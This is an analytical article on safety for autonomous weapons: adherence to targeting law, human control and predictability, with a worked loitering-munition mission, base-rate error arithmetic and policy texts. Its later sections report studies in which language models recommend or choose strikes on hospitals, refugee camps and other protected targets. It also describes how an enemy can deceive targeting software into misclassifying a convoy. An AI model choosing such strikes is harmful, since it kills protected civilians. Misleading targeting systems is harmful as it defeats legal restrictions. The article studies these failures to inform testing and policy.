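# What "safe" means for military AI: keeping to targeting restrictions, staying under human control, and behaving predictably in new situations

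## Autonomous weapons and the three meanings of "safe"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Since the early 1990s Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's current definition. Tanks may not emit a signal, so a weapon that hunts them has to recognise them by their appearance, which image-recognition software now makes possible. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio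 control.

Almost everyone who argues about autonomous weapons wants them to be safe, but people mean different things by "safe". Some mean that the weapon reliably keeps to its targeting restrictions (adherence), which are the limits that the law, the commander's orders or the mission set on what, where, when and how it may attack. Others mean that people can monitor the weapon and stop or correct it in time (controllability). Still others mean that people can foresee what the weapon will do, even in untested conditions (predictability). A weapon can have one of these properties and lack another, so people can honestly disagree about whether the same drone is safe.

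### One mission, from launch to impact

Suppose a brigade launches a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and then dives on its target. The commander gives it 40 minutes to destroy enemy armoured vehicles inside a 10 km by 10 km box. It must not attack the hospital in the box or any enemy soldiers who surrender, and some may surrender during those 40 minutes. A radio link connects the munition to an operator, but the enemy may jam the link.

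The crew begins activation on the ground by loading the corners of the box, the time limit and a no-strike zone around the hospital. It also chooses the target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The Harpy's target profile is a radar signal, while this munition's is whatever pattern an image classifier has learned from a large set of labelled pictures of armoured vehicles. If the link fails after launch, the crew can no longer influence the attack.

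Now suppose the munition searches the box, flying at 100 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide. In 40 minutes it flies about 67 km and covers roughly 33 of the box's 100 square kilometres, if it never covers the same ground twice. So at launch nobody can know which vehicle the camera will detect, where that vehicle will be, or who will be next to it.

To detect a possible target, the software picks out a patch of the image that differs from its surroundings, such as something warm and the size of a vehicle. The classifier then compares the patch with the target profile and outputs a score, say 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how closely the patch resembles the training pictures, not whether the vehicle is a lawful target. A tank whose crew has just climbed out with raised hands may score as high as one that is about to fire, unless the designers have built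 in a way to distinguish them.

The weapon's decision to engage is a set of comparisons. The software checks whether the score is above the threshold that the engineers or the commander chose, whether the vehicle is inside the box and outside the no-strike zone, and whether there is time left. A careful design also requires the score to stay above the threshold over many frames of video. If every check passes, the autonomous munition attacks. Under closer supervision, it would first send the picture to the operator and either wait for consent or allow a few seconds for a veto, but neither works if the link is jammed.

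The dive takes seconds. Terminal guidance, the software that steers the final approach, keeps the vehicle in the centre of the image until the warhead explodes. Below a certain height, the munition can no longer turn away. If the 40 minutes run out before the dive begins, the munition destroys itself in the air, crashes on empty ground or, in some designs, flies back and lands.

### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

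The most often borrowed definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering to the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons that let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The common shorthand is human in the loop for semi-autonomous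 weapons, human on the loop for supervised ones, and human out of the loop for other autonomous weapons.

On these definitions the brigade's munition is autonomous, even though a commander drew the box and named the kind of target. Under the Directive's glossary, a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, and "armoured vehicles in this box" is a class. The same drone with the same software would have counted as semi-autonomous if the brigade had sent it after four particular tanks that a scout was watching, and had taken care that no other vehicles were likely to come into the camera's view. Just Security does not discuss this rule, but objects that the department has not made clear how tightly bound a specific target group must be. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against one formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones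 arrive. The Directive does not settle whether the drones may then look for the tanks one by one.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on how it is used as much as on its hardware. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones as plausibly able to carry out a whole attack alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage.

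Officials sometimes describe the Directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require an operator in the loop, and it lays out a procedure for approving weapons without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that "human judgment" means human involvement in how, when, where and why a force employs the weapon, which need not include manual control. The brigade's munition would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding,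 unless the deputy secretary waived the review for urgent military need.

The department also maintains that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This claim describes present practice and is compatible with the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The unpublished doctrine allows that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

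Other governments and organisations mostly use a definition close to the American one. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the same broad idea in the positions of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. In 2026 the expert group that meets under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds the condition that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood consider that still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground. The broad definition covers radar-homing missiles, missile defences and even land mines, though the Pentagon's Directive expressly excludes mines.

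A definition can also be too narrow, or can settle the argument in advance. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Other definitions require the weapon to keep learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood reject this requirement because a weapon that may rewrite its own program almost certainly cannot go through the testing that militaries require before fielding. Accepting such a definition also means accepting that autonomous weapons are unpredictable before examining any of them.

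### The law that applies to every attack

Whatever the weapon's category, its users must comply with international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. The law also gives special protection to hospitals and forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered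 or are too badly wounded to fight. States wrote these rules into the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and lawyers widely regard their core as customary law that also binds states outside the protocol, including the United States.

A no-strike zone on the loitering munition's map can serve as a proxy for the duty to spare the hospital. The duty to spare people who surrender has no proxy that simple, because they may surrender anywhere in the munition's operating area at any time.

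### All three senses in the official texts

American policy covers adherence, controllability and predictability, though mostly under other names. They appear most densely in Directive 3000.09, in a short list of what testing, training and doctrine must establish with "sufficient confidence" about every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

The Department of Defense requires that the weapon function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This is a demanding standard of predictability because an adaptive adversary works to upset expectations, for example by welding sheet metal over a tank until it looks like a shed. Even strong performance against familiar vehicles on a familiar range does not meet the requirement. The Directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" as part of testing.

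The same list requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. Keeping to the limits is adherence, and the duty to stop or ask adds control. Jamming prevents the brigade's munition from asking, so it would have to break off at minute 40 or at the edge of the box. An onboard clock makes the time limit easy to keep. The area limit is harder, because an enemy who jams the radio may also jam satellite navigation, and a munition without a position fix may leave the box without detecting that it has. The commander's "intentions" also include more than the numbers the crew entered, and the mission plan may have no field for the intention that nobody who has surrendered should be killed.

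Finally, the weapon must be robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". In the glossary, failure includes malfunctions and coding errors, but also human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a munition that attacks an inflatable tank has failed even if every component worked. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department expressly rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never engages. The Directive gives no figure for the acceptable level, but makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

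An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition depends mainly on intention, so if a commander mistakes a school for a barracks and orders a strike on it, a weapon that hits the school has done what its users intended. The Directive covers that kind of error in a separate rule, which requires the people who authorise, direct and operate these weapons to act with care and follow the law of war.

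Separate provisions on controllability require that trained operators can readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. They do not create a general duty to provide an override in flight, since the definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons with and without one.

The Directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. Under the principle "reliable", AI must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses" for as long as it is in service. The principle therefore covers only a weapon's operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The principle "governable" requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences,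 and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. It does not specify whether a person must have that ability or whether an automatic cut-off is enough. For a munition out of radio contact, only an automatic cut-off is possible.

A more recent set of definitions comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June and which also orders an update of the Directive within 90 days. It commits the national security agencies to AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each quality separately:

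- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

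Reliability and steerability fall under adherence to targeting restrictions, provided that those restrictions are among the requirements and objectives. Controllability has nearly its everyday meaning, except that the definition requires monitoring outcomes and taking corrective action without setting a time limit. An official who grounds every munition of the same type the morning after a wrongful strike would meet that definition. The Directive's account of supervised weapons is stricter, because the operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

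None of the four definitions in the White House memorandum covers predictability, meaning how well people can know in advance what a system will do. Robustness comes closest, but it describes how well the system performs. A munition that always breaks off its attack when snow covers the ground is predictable but not robust. Another might lose little accuracy in snow on average but still be unpredictable, because no one could have guessed where its few errors would occur. The Directive's phrase "function as anticipated" is closer to the third sense of "safe" than anything in the newer memorandum.

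A policy that contains these words may not be followed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published the answers of 10 officials who worked on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them told the auditors their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, 2021 guidelines developed from earlier ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten answers are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The tenets are also set out in a memo that lacks the force of a department instruction, so these officials had not necessarily broken any rule.

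### What ordinary weapon safety covers

Armed forces had safety rules for weapons long before autonomous weapons. A shell must not explode in storage, and a missile must not launch while a technician is working on it. The Department of Defense's Directive covers such requirements under "weapon system safety rules", which are meant to prevent mishaps, meaning unintended death or injury, occupational illness, and unintended damage to equipment, property or the environment. For example, engineers use fuzes that stay unarmed until the munition is well away from its launcher.

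A loitering munition can pass all of those checks and still attack an ambulance. Adherence, controllability and predictability concern the harm a weapon does when it is used as a weapon, and even a perfect fuze does not improve them. The two kinds of safety overlap at the end of an aborted mission, when a live warhead has to come down somewhere in the operating area.

### Who stresses which sense

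When the US government defends autonomous weapons abroad, it talks mostly about adherence to targeting restrictions. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. At home, its spokespeople tend to answer critics with assurances about human control.

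Campaigners start with human control. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". The three organisations also worry about adherence to targeting restrictions. The risks they list include unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks, as well as the erosion of accountability.

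The Red Cross puts the most emphasis on predictability. In November 2026 the CCW states agreed to work towards an instrument for two years, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross responded by urging a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans. The ban on targeting humans would apply even to predictable weapons, so even the Red Cross does not base its case on predictability alone.

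## Safe as attacking only permitted targets

Some people judge a weapon's safety by whether it hits only permitted targets. International humanitarian law restricts whom and what people may attack, but it does not explicitly require a person to aim or release the weapon. So on this view, a machine that keeps to its targeting restrictions more reliably than soldiers would in its place is the safer weapon, because it kills fewer people whom the law protects.

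The US government took roughly this position in its 2018 paper for the CCW. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not shoot first to protect themselves and do not fire out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. He expects a better record than people have, not perfection. The legal paper *Out of the loop* takes a similar view, that what matters is whether the weapons comply with the norms states have already set to balance military necessity against humanity.

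*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives a fuller version of the argument. It holds that the rule of distinction governs attacks, so it is a mistake to ask whether autonomous weapons as such can tell soldiers from civilians. A bomb cannot tell them apart, but armies still use bombs lawfully because people choose where to drop them.

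The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there alongside the military staff, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. Suppose the target is important enough that proportionality would allow up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The attacker expects the quadcopter to shoot three to five civilians by mistake, because its software confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols. The article concludes that the attacker may use the quadcopter and that choosing the bomb would be illegal, because the rule of precautions requires the means that harms civilians less.

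The drone picks out the cleaner and shoots him, whereas the bomb kills him incidentally, so one can object that the drone strike makes a civilian the object of attack. The article argues that the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases, because the drone is not an agent and only carries out a process that the commander started. This is convincing for a single building, but less so for the brigade's loitering munition, whose commander has chosen only a class of vehicles and a box. The wider the box, the harder it is to treat everything that happens inside it as one attack on one military objective. The example also depends on the attacker knowing before launch that the drone will wrongly shoot three to five people and not ten.

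Keeping to targeting restrictions is also only as useful as the restrictions themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a battlefield test two years earlier, in which ten autonomous quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. If the report is right, the drones had no limit on the type of target they could attack, so they could not have violated one, and any protection for civilians came from the choice of where and when to launch.

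### Which restrictions a machine can check

Software checks limits on position and time with arithmetic. Engineers can prove that it compares coordinates or clock times correctly for every possible input, which they cannot do for anything that involves a camera. The weak point is the position fix, which an enemy can jam.

A no-strike list resembles these limits in that the software only has to compare coordinates, but its value depends on the data. A clinic that moved into a school last week is missing from the list until somebody adds it, and an ambulance has no fixed coordinates. Afina (2024) makes a related point in *Combat Code Compliance*, treating the data used to train targeting software as a key place to build in compliance with the law, well before anyone deploys the system.

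Limits on which kinds of object a system may attack depend on its ability to recognise them, and engineers can only estimate a classifier's error rate from examples. Some protected objects are designed to be easy to recognise. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, finding the Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is encouraging, but a demonstration on one hospital doesn't establish the error rate for muddy, half-hidden or deliberately covered markings.

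Other restrictions require a judgement about context. Surrender is probably the easiest of these for a machine to apply. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that an attacker has to recognise a signal rather than infer what the soldier is thinking, because the First Additional Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Soldiers can signal surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands or a white flag, aircraft by waggling their wings, and ships by lowering their flags.

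Wounds are harder to recognise. The law protects people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, so long as they do not keep fighting, but a camera a few hundred metres up may not show whether a man is lying still or dying. The article points out that the legal test is only whether the attacker *should* have recognised the condition, given the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench therefore has to spare wounded men whom a pilot could not have identified. On its own, this standard would give armies an incentive to buy weapons with poor cameras. But according to the article, a weapon's limitations also affect where its users may send it, and some missions cannot justify the risk.

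In civil wars, the software would also need to identify civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, since they lose their protection only while they do so. An image alone may be enough to identify someone aiming a rifle at friendly troops, but it is usually not enough to identify a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone. In some places, ordinary civilians also carry rifles for self-protection. The article mentions the conservative solution of treating everybody as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of participation. The weapon would then miss many lawful targets, but an army that cares most about keeping to targeting restrictions should accept that.

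Proportionality is the hardest case, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plan and on what has happened since launch. Destroying the tenth tank of a company that is already retreating may bring much less advantage than destroying the first. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that it is arguably not technically possible to do so. As a partial workaround, the commander can judge proportionality before launch, for the worst case that seems likely, and give the software a crude substitute such as "do not attack if more than two people are within 50 metres of the vehicle". The software then only has to count people, but it can still miscount them, and the commander's judgement may be out of date 35 minutes after launch.

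### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's best-known design, published in 2009, is the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor is separate software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon, and the weapon cannot fire unless the governor permits it.

The governor stores two sets of rules in a form that a computer can evaluate. Prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking medical vehicles, come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, such as an order to destroy armoured vehicles in the box, come from the mission. An attack must violate no prohibition and be required by at least one obligation. If it meets both conditions, the governor estimates the collateral damage for the available weapons and ways of attacking, and looks for an option whose expected harm is acceptable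 given the target's military importance. If there is none, the governor withholds permission.

This has advantages over a single large program that does everything. The default is not to fire. Lawyers can read the rules, and engineers can check the logic separately from the rest of the software. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes a similar list. One of its rules blocks any attack forbidden by the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Under another, the weapon keeps tracking a target that has complied with a demand to surrender but does not attack it. A rule called "Gotcha" lets the weapon learn from observation that a target is hostile and then attack. That rule fits poorly with the others because it relies on the part of the system that is hardest to check to make the most difficult judgement.

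The governor relies on the perception software's description of the world, so an error in that description can lead it to permit a prohibited attack. Suppose the brigade's munition films an ambulance and the classifier labels it an armoured personnel carrier with a score of 0.94. The governor's rules contain no prohibition on attacking armoured personnel carriers, and its orders are to destroy them, so it applies its rules correctly and permits the attack. Requiring a higher score helps only if mistaken identifications tend to get lower scores, and classifiers sometimes give them very high ones.

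An enemy can also exploit a system that follows the rules. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes a scenario in which a convoy of unmanned vehicles tricks the defenders' software into classifying it as protected. The software recommends holding fire, the system that controls the strikes accepts the classification, and minutes later the convoy releases loitering munitions. Designers who fear this trick will be tempted to require more proof before the software classifies anything as protected, which would put real ambulances at greater risk.

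### Why a 1% error rate can mean that half the attacks are wrong

Even a good classifier can select mostly unlawful targets when lawful ones are rare. Suppose the munition's camera passes over 1,000 vehicle-like objects, of which 10 are lawful targets and 990 are civilian cars, tractors, ambulances and sheds. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95% of the lawful targets and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it labels 1% of the other objects as targets.

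The classifier will then correctly identify about 9.5 targets (95% of 10) and wrongly identify about 9.9 other objects (1% of 990). Slightly more than half of its identifications are wrong, even though it classifies about 99% of all the objects correctly. Lowering the false-positive rate makes a large difference:

| False-positive rate | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Share that is wrong |
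|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

If *p* is the share of objects that are lawful targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of target identifications that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, this share depends mainly on *f*.

The same formula shows why location matters so much. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, the classifier with the 1% false-positive rate would correctly identify 475 of them and wrongly flag only 5 of the other objects. The same weapon could be acceptable against an armoured column in open country and terrible on a busy road. This supports the claim in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that particular uses of a weapon have to be judged. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is also of very little use to a commander without an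 estimate of what else is in the box.

Engineers can lower the false-positive rate by raising the classifier's score threshold, but the munition will miss more real targets. They can also require the same classification over many frames of video. This removes random errors but does much less about systematic ones, since a wooden shed that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble a tank in the next 50. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a radar that detects metal, is more useful because its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the camera's. The radar would reject the shed but not a metal tractor.

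### Lavender and its 10% error rate

The best-known error figure from a real war is for software that proposed people as targets but did not attack them. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used this software, called Lavender, to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people, and that a manual check of a sample had found about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

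The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 10% figure rests on anonymous testimony about an internal check whose method outsiders cannot examine. Such a check can measure only whether the software's classifications matched the checkers' own idea of a militant.

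If the 10% figure is roughly right, it illustrates the base-rate problem, because it is the share of *marked* people who were wrongly marked, not the false-positive rate. +972 reported that Lavender rated most of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700, or about 0.16% of the population. Even an error rate that low could have put thousands of civilians on a list of suspected militants.

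Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and a related system, Gospel, could in principle have passed the formal legal review that states carry out on new weapons. They think the problem is how the systems are used, particularly how quickly they produce targets and how many they produce. The number matters because a constant error rate does more damage as the target list gets longer.

### Thin evidence on recognising people who have surrendered

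The perception problem is most serious for people who have stopped fighting. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that most protected people carry no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to recognise from camera or infrared images that somebody is wounded, unarmed or surrendering. The paper proposes that the weapon do this by itself and inform the operator if possible.

Opinions differ on how hard it is for machines to recognise surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* states that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and that some existing autonomous platforms already do, but it gives no error rate. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* is more cautious and describes a range of recognition problems, including basic signs of surrender and possibly people who are out of the fight, as "easy to difficult,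 but not impossible". Surrender may well be easy to recognise when a man stands in the open with his hands up, but it is harder when one of four crew members waves a shirt from behind a burning vehicle and the other three may still be armed.

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports President Zelenskyy's announcement that Russian soldiers surrendered in an operation without Ukrainian infantry. The robots were unmanned but not necessarily autonomous, and the article cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that people still make all the attack decisions in Ukraine. That finding is hard to reconcile with the reported test near Bakhmut, which Small Wars Journal calls a one-off. The surrenders are therefore evidence that soldiers will try to give themselves up to a robot, but not that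 software would notice.

### Language models that know the rules and break them

Large language models can read legal manuals, which gives some hope that they could supply the judgement that image classifiers lack. Armed forces are considering these models mainly for planning and advising commanders, so the studies so far concern attacks that a model recommends.

Language models can answer most questions about military rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models did worse on questions about the treatment of detainees, intent, duty and moral responsibility.

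These scores somewhat overstate the models' grasp of targeting rules. The sample questions have three options, so guessing would get about a third of them right. One describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians. The model can answer that any civilian death makes the strike illegal, that the strike may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take precautions, or that nothing protects civilians who die incidentally. Someone who had never heard of proportionality would probably choose the middle answer. Another is about how quickly an ethics official should reply to an enquiry about a senior officer's financial disclosure form, which has little to do with targeting.

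Applying the rules is harder, because nobody points out which one is relevant. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models had to recommend a course of action in situations that included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. The compliance score measures how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, and the large open models between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27%. The small models often recommended direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

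Models that recognised more of the relevant constraints also broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to recognise that a rule applies. The ethical governor has much the same weakness. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 8.1%. The three commercial models refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was just as bad.

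The small models matter most for weapons, because a munition that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries. To fit a model onto a small computer, engineers often store its internal numbers with less precision. When Li and colleagues cut the precision of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, from 16 bits to 4, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. The 4-bit version still took about 17 seconds per decision on average, long enough for the brigade's munition to fly almost half a kilometre.

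The exact scores may be unreliable because three of the nine language models tested also did the marking, by majority vote, using criteria written by three military lawyers. One of those three models, Claude Opus 4.6, came first. This overlap is very unlikely to explain the gap between 92% and 31%, but it could affect the order of the leading models.

A model may also choose an illegal target that it has correctly identified. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In every run, six copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on a refugee camp, a religious gathering and a civilian hospital, all plainly named. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in about a sixth of its runs, GPT-4o in about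 a third and LLaMA-3.1 in two-thirds.

Real planning software would presumably not offer "civilian hospital" as an option, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such strikes would happen in practice. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Still, a low rate can add up to several civilian strikes over a run. A run allows up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3), and LLaMA-3.1 made 3.47 civilian strikes per run on average, or about 1.4% of that maximum. A test that posed a few isolated questions could easily have missed a rate that low.

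All of these models have newer successors, so the scores will soon be outdated. The difference between stating a rule and noticing that it applies will probably last longer, which is a good reason to test behaviour rather than knowledge.

### How to test for adherence

To test whether a weapon keeps to its targeting restrictions, evaluators need to give it many chances to break them. They can fly the munition with its normal sensors and software but no warhead, over a range where they know the position and status of every object. Onboard equipment records each identification, each score and each moment when the software would have committed to an attack.

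The evaluators place a few lawful targets on the range, and many more things that the munition must not attack. Some of these should be easy, such as a marked ambulance or a family car. Borderline cases are more informative: an excavator with its arm raised like a gun barrel, an ambulance with mud over its red cross, a tank whose crew is standing beside it with raised hands, or a lawful target ten metres outside the permitted area. The evaluators need to decide the right answer for each case before the flight, with lawyers present, because afterwards they may be tempted to reclassify an embarrassing result as a grey area.

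The score is the number of wrong attacks per opportunity, where an opportunity is any occasion on which the munition could have attacked a prohibited target. Evaluators have to count opportunities separately for each restriction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the munition wrongly attacks 2 of 400 civilian lorries and 6 of 30 tanks whose crews have surrendered. The overall error rate of 1.9% (8 of 430) sounds tolerable, but the 20% rate for surrendered crews is not. Evaluators should also report how many lawful targets the munition missed, because otherwise a munition that never attacks would get a perfect score.

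Researchers who develop military image recognition commonly use other measures, such as precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses both to evaluate a detector on a set of 1,700 drone images, in versions that include thermal and night vision. These are sensible measures for improving a detector. But precision depends on how common the targets are in the test images, as the base-rate example shows, and it gives the same weight to mistaking a rock for a tank as to mistaking an ambulance for one.

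An Australian study of human shooters offers a useful design for testing borderline cases. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets filmed scenes in which a stranger approached a soldier, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. In one series, the stranger wore civilian or military clothes and held a rifle or a camera, and the screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none, making 12 combinations. The labels, which imitated an AI system's output, made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions in these fairly simple scenes. The design matters more for weapon testing than this result does, because evaluators who change one feature at a time can learn whether the software responds to the rifle or only to the uniform.

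After a trial, somebody has to work out what the mistakes have in common, usually by looking through the images by hand. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried to speed this up by using models that process both images and text to group a classifier's errors and describe each group in words. On military images, the method grouped the errors by their surroundings, although the descriptions of different groups overlapped. Even rough groups would be useful to a commander. Knowing that the classifier makes mistakes at the edge of woods, and not just that it is wrong 1.9% of the time, would let the commander add a restriction on where to send the munition.

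How many trials are enough is a separate statistical question, and a trial in summer says little about snow.

### Confining the weapon to radars, ships and missiles

Critics of this definition of safety argue that a target profile cannot capture a legal judgement, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on what the target's owner is doing, what is next to the target and what the attack would achieve. Assaad and Dorsey add that a dataset covering every aspect of a battlefield is almost impossible to assemble, so simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield either.

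Supporters can accept much of this and answer that many weapons do not need that judgement. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or in development target equipment. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has no civilian missiles to confuse them with. The article argues that warships do not have civilian lookalikes either, and that military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry electronic identification. The claim about speed does not hold for military transport planes, which are no faster than airliners, but the general argument is strong. In the base-rate formula, confining a weapon to such targets raises *p* and lowers *f*.

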